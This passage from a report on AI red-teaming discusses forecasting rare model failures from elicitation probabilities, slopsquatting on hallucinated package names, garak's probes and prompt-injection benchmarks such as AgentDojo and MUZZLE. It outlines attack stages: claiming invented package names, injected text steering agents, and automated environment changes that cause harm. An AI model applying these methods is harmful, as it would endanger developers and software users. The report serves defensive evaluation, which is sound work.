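If each environment counts as one trial instead, the upper bound is 2.7 percent of environments. That rate is about ten times higher, but it measures something different. Tests of invented names have the same problem when they repeat a question. Spracklen and colleagues found that many requests produced the original name every time and many others never did, so repeating 100 requests ten times reveals much less than making 1,000 different requests.

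A larger test doesn't help if it covers the wrong failures. Anthropic's bound applies to injected instructions like those in its 110 environments, and 250,000 hijacking attempts provide no upper bound on how often a model invents a package name.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this by estimating the probability that a given request would produce a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording whether one answer was bad. A request that looks safe after one try may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad answer.

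The riskiest request in a set tends to become riskier as the set grows, simply because a larger set is more likely to include an unusual request. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. They converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the highest scores, the relationship between the score and its rarity is close to a straight line. If only one request in *n* has a score above ψ, then

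log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger values of *n*. A test with 1,000 requests could then give an estimate of the worst request among 100,000.

Most of the experiments concerned requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test of forecasts for the riskiest request, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated that risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is useful to someone who would otherwise know only that no failure had occurred yet.

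Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests. For requests with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, this is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 10 million requests had a one-in-10-million chance of failure, no single request would look dangerous in a test, but the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 percent.

The method would add little to a test of whether a model invents names at all, because some requests produce an invented name every time. It might help with rarer and more serious failures, such as an agent that installs a package despite a warning in a tool's output. It might also help with individual names. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of particular outputs directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers.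 A developer could do the same for a package name it was worried about. Jones and colleagues did not test either use.

Their method assumes that the requests in the test resemble those after release. They point out that data from a trial release can help with this, but not with changes over time. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of *p* would not show that *h* had risen.

### A wider meaning of red-teaming

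The argument that red-teaming misses these failures depends partly on defining red-teaming narrowly. Researchers who collect the package names that models invent are taking a slopsquatter's first step. Tracking registrations shows which names an attacker could still claim, and publishing a harmless package under an invented name reproduces most of the attack. If this work counts as red-teaming, then red-teaming found slopsquatting before there was good evidence that criminals used it.

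Any developer can test a model for invented package names with an existing red-teaming tool. The free tool garak (Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit) has, by its own description, more than 190 probes, each of which tests for a type of weakness. garak's page *Package Hallucination* describes a group of probes that ask a model for code and check whether it uses packages that don't exist. The page warns that outsiders could squat on the names.

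However, the tool needs careful setup. According to garak's documentation, its default list of Python packages dates from December 9, 2021. With that list, the detector would count a genuine package from 2024 as invented. With a newer list, it could miss invented names that somebody has since registered. Checking publication dates, as Churilov did, avoids both mistakes.

A model's general programming ability is a poor substitute for testing which package names it invents. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, 2025) reports that models with higher scores on the HumanEval coding benchmark tend to invent fewer packages, and suggests using the score as a rough guide. But the score doesn't show which names a registry should block. The relationship may also not hold in some languages, since Zheng and colleagues found that larger models were no better at avoiding invented names in Rust.

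*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current red-teaming concentrates on technical flaws in models and neglects what cybersecurity has learned about testing whole systems. This focus leaves out attacks like slopsquatting, which depends on the package registry as well as the model. The paper also treats red-teaming as only a small part of the tools AI security needs.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviews recent cases and the research literature. It considers red-teaming valuable as a broad idea, but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company that cited its prompt-injection results as evidence that its model resists slopsquatting would deserve that criticism, though the results would still be useful for judging prompt injection.

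The tests' coverage matters more than their name. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) suggests that the main aim of red-teaming is coverage, a comprehensive view of all the ways a system can cause harm. By that standard, developers' published tests still have a gap, even though researchers have found the failure. Churilov's list reached PyPI only after all five models were publicly available. If a law or contract requires red-teaming but doesn't specify what it must cover, a developer could satisfy it by testing only hostile prompts and injected text.

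The wider kinds of red-teaming also have gaps, because most test one stage of an attack at a time. Even the HalluSquatting trial, which covered whole attacks, couldn't show how often real attackers claim hallucinated names.

MUZZLE's automatic search could help combine the stages. A similar system could vary the packages in a private registry, the products in a shop or the wording of a page, and keep the changes that caused harm without giving the agent an instruction. The attacks on KataGo show how much such a search can find. The designers would have to limit what the search may change, because otherwise it would probably rediscover prompt injection, which is often the easiest way to make an agent fail.

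| Type of test | Does it show the model's own error? | Does it show an attacker preparing for the error? | Does it show the agent acting on the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts | Rarely, since the test looks for harmful help | No | No |
| Injected text, as in AgentDojo | No, the attacker supplies the goal | No, the tester writes the text | No, only whether the agent obeys |
| Simulated websites with injected text, as in MUZZLE | Partly, as with the fake login page | No, the tester plays the attacker | Partly, but only after an instruction |
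| Dark-pattern and scam benchmarks | Yes | No, the tester builds the trap | Yes |
| Measurements of invented names, including garak's probes | Yes | No, unless testers recheck the names later | No |
| Monitoring of registrations | No, it needs a list of names from another test | Partly, since the owner's motive is often unclear | No |
| Harmless packages on a public registry | Sometimes, if other records link the name to a model | No, the researcher takes the attacker's place | Yes, if the package identifies the program that installed it |
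| Agents run by testers who hold the wrong names, as in the HalluSquatting trial | Yes | No, the tester plays the attacker | Yes |
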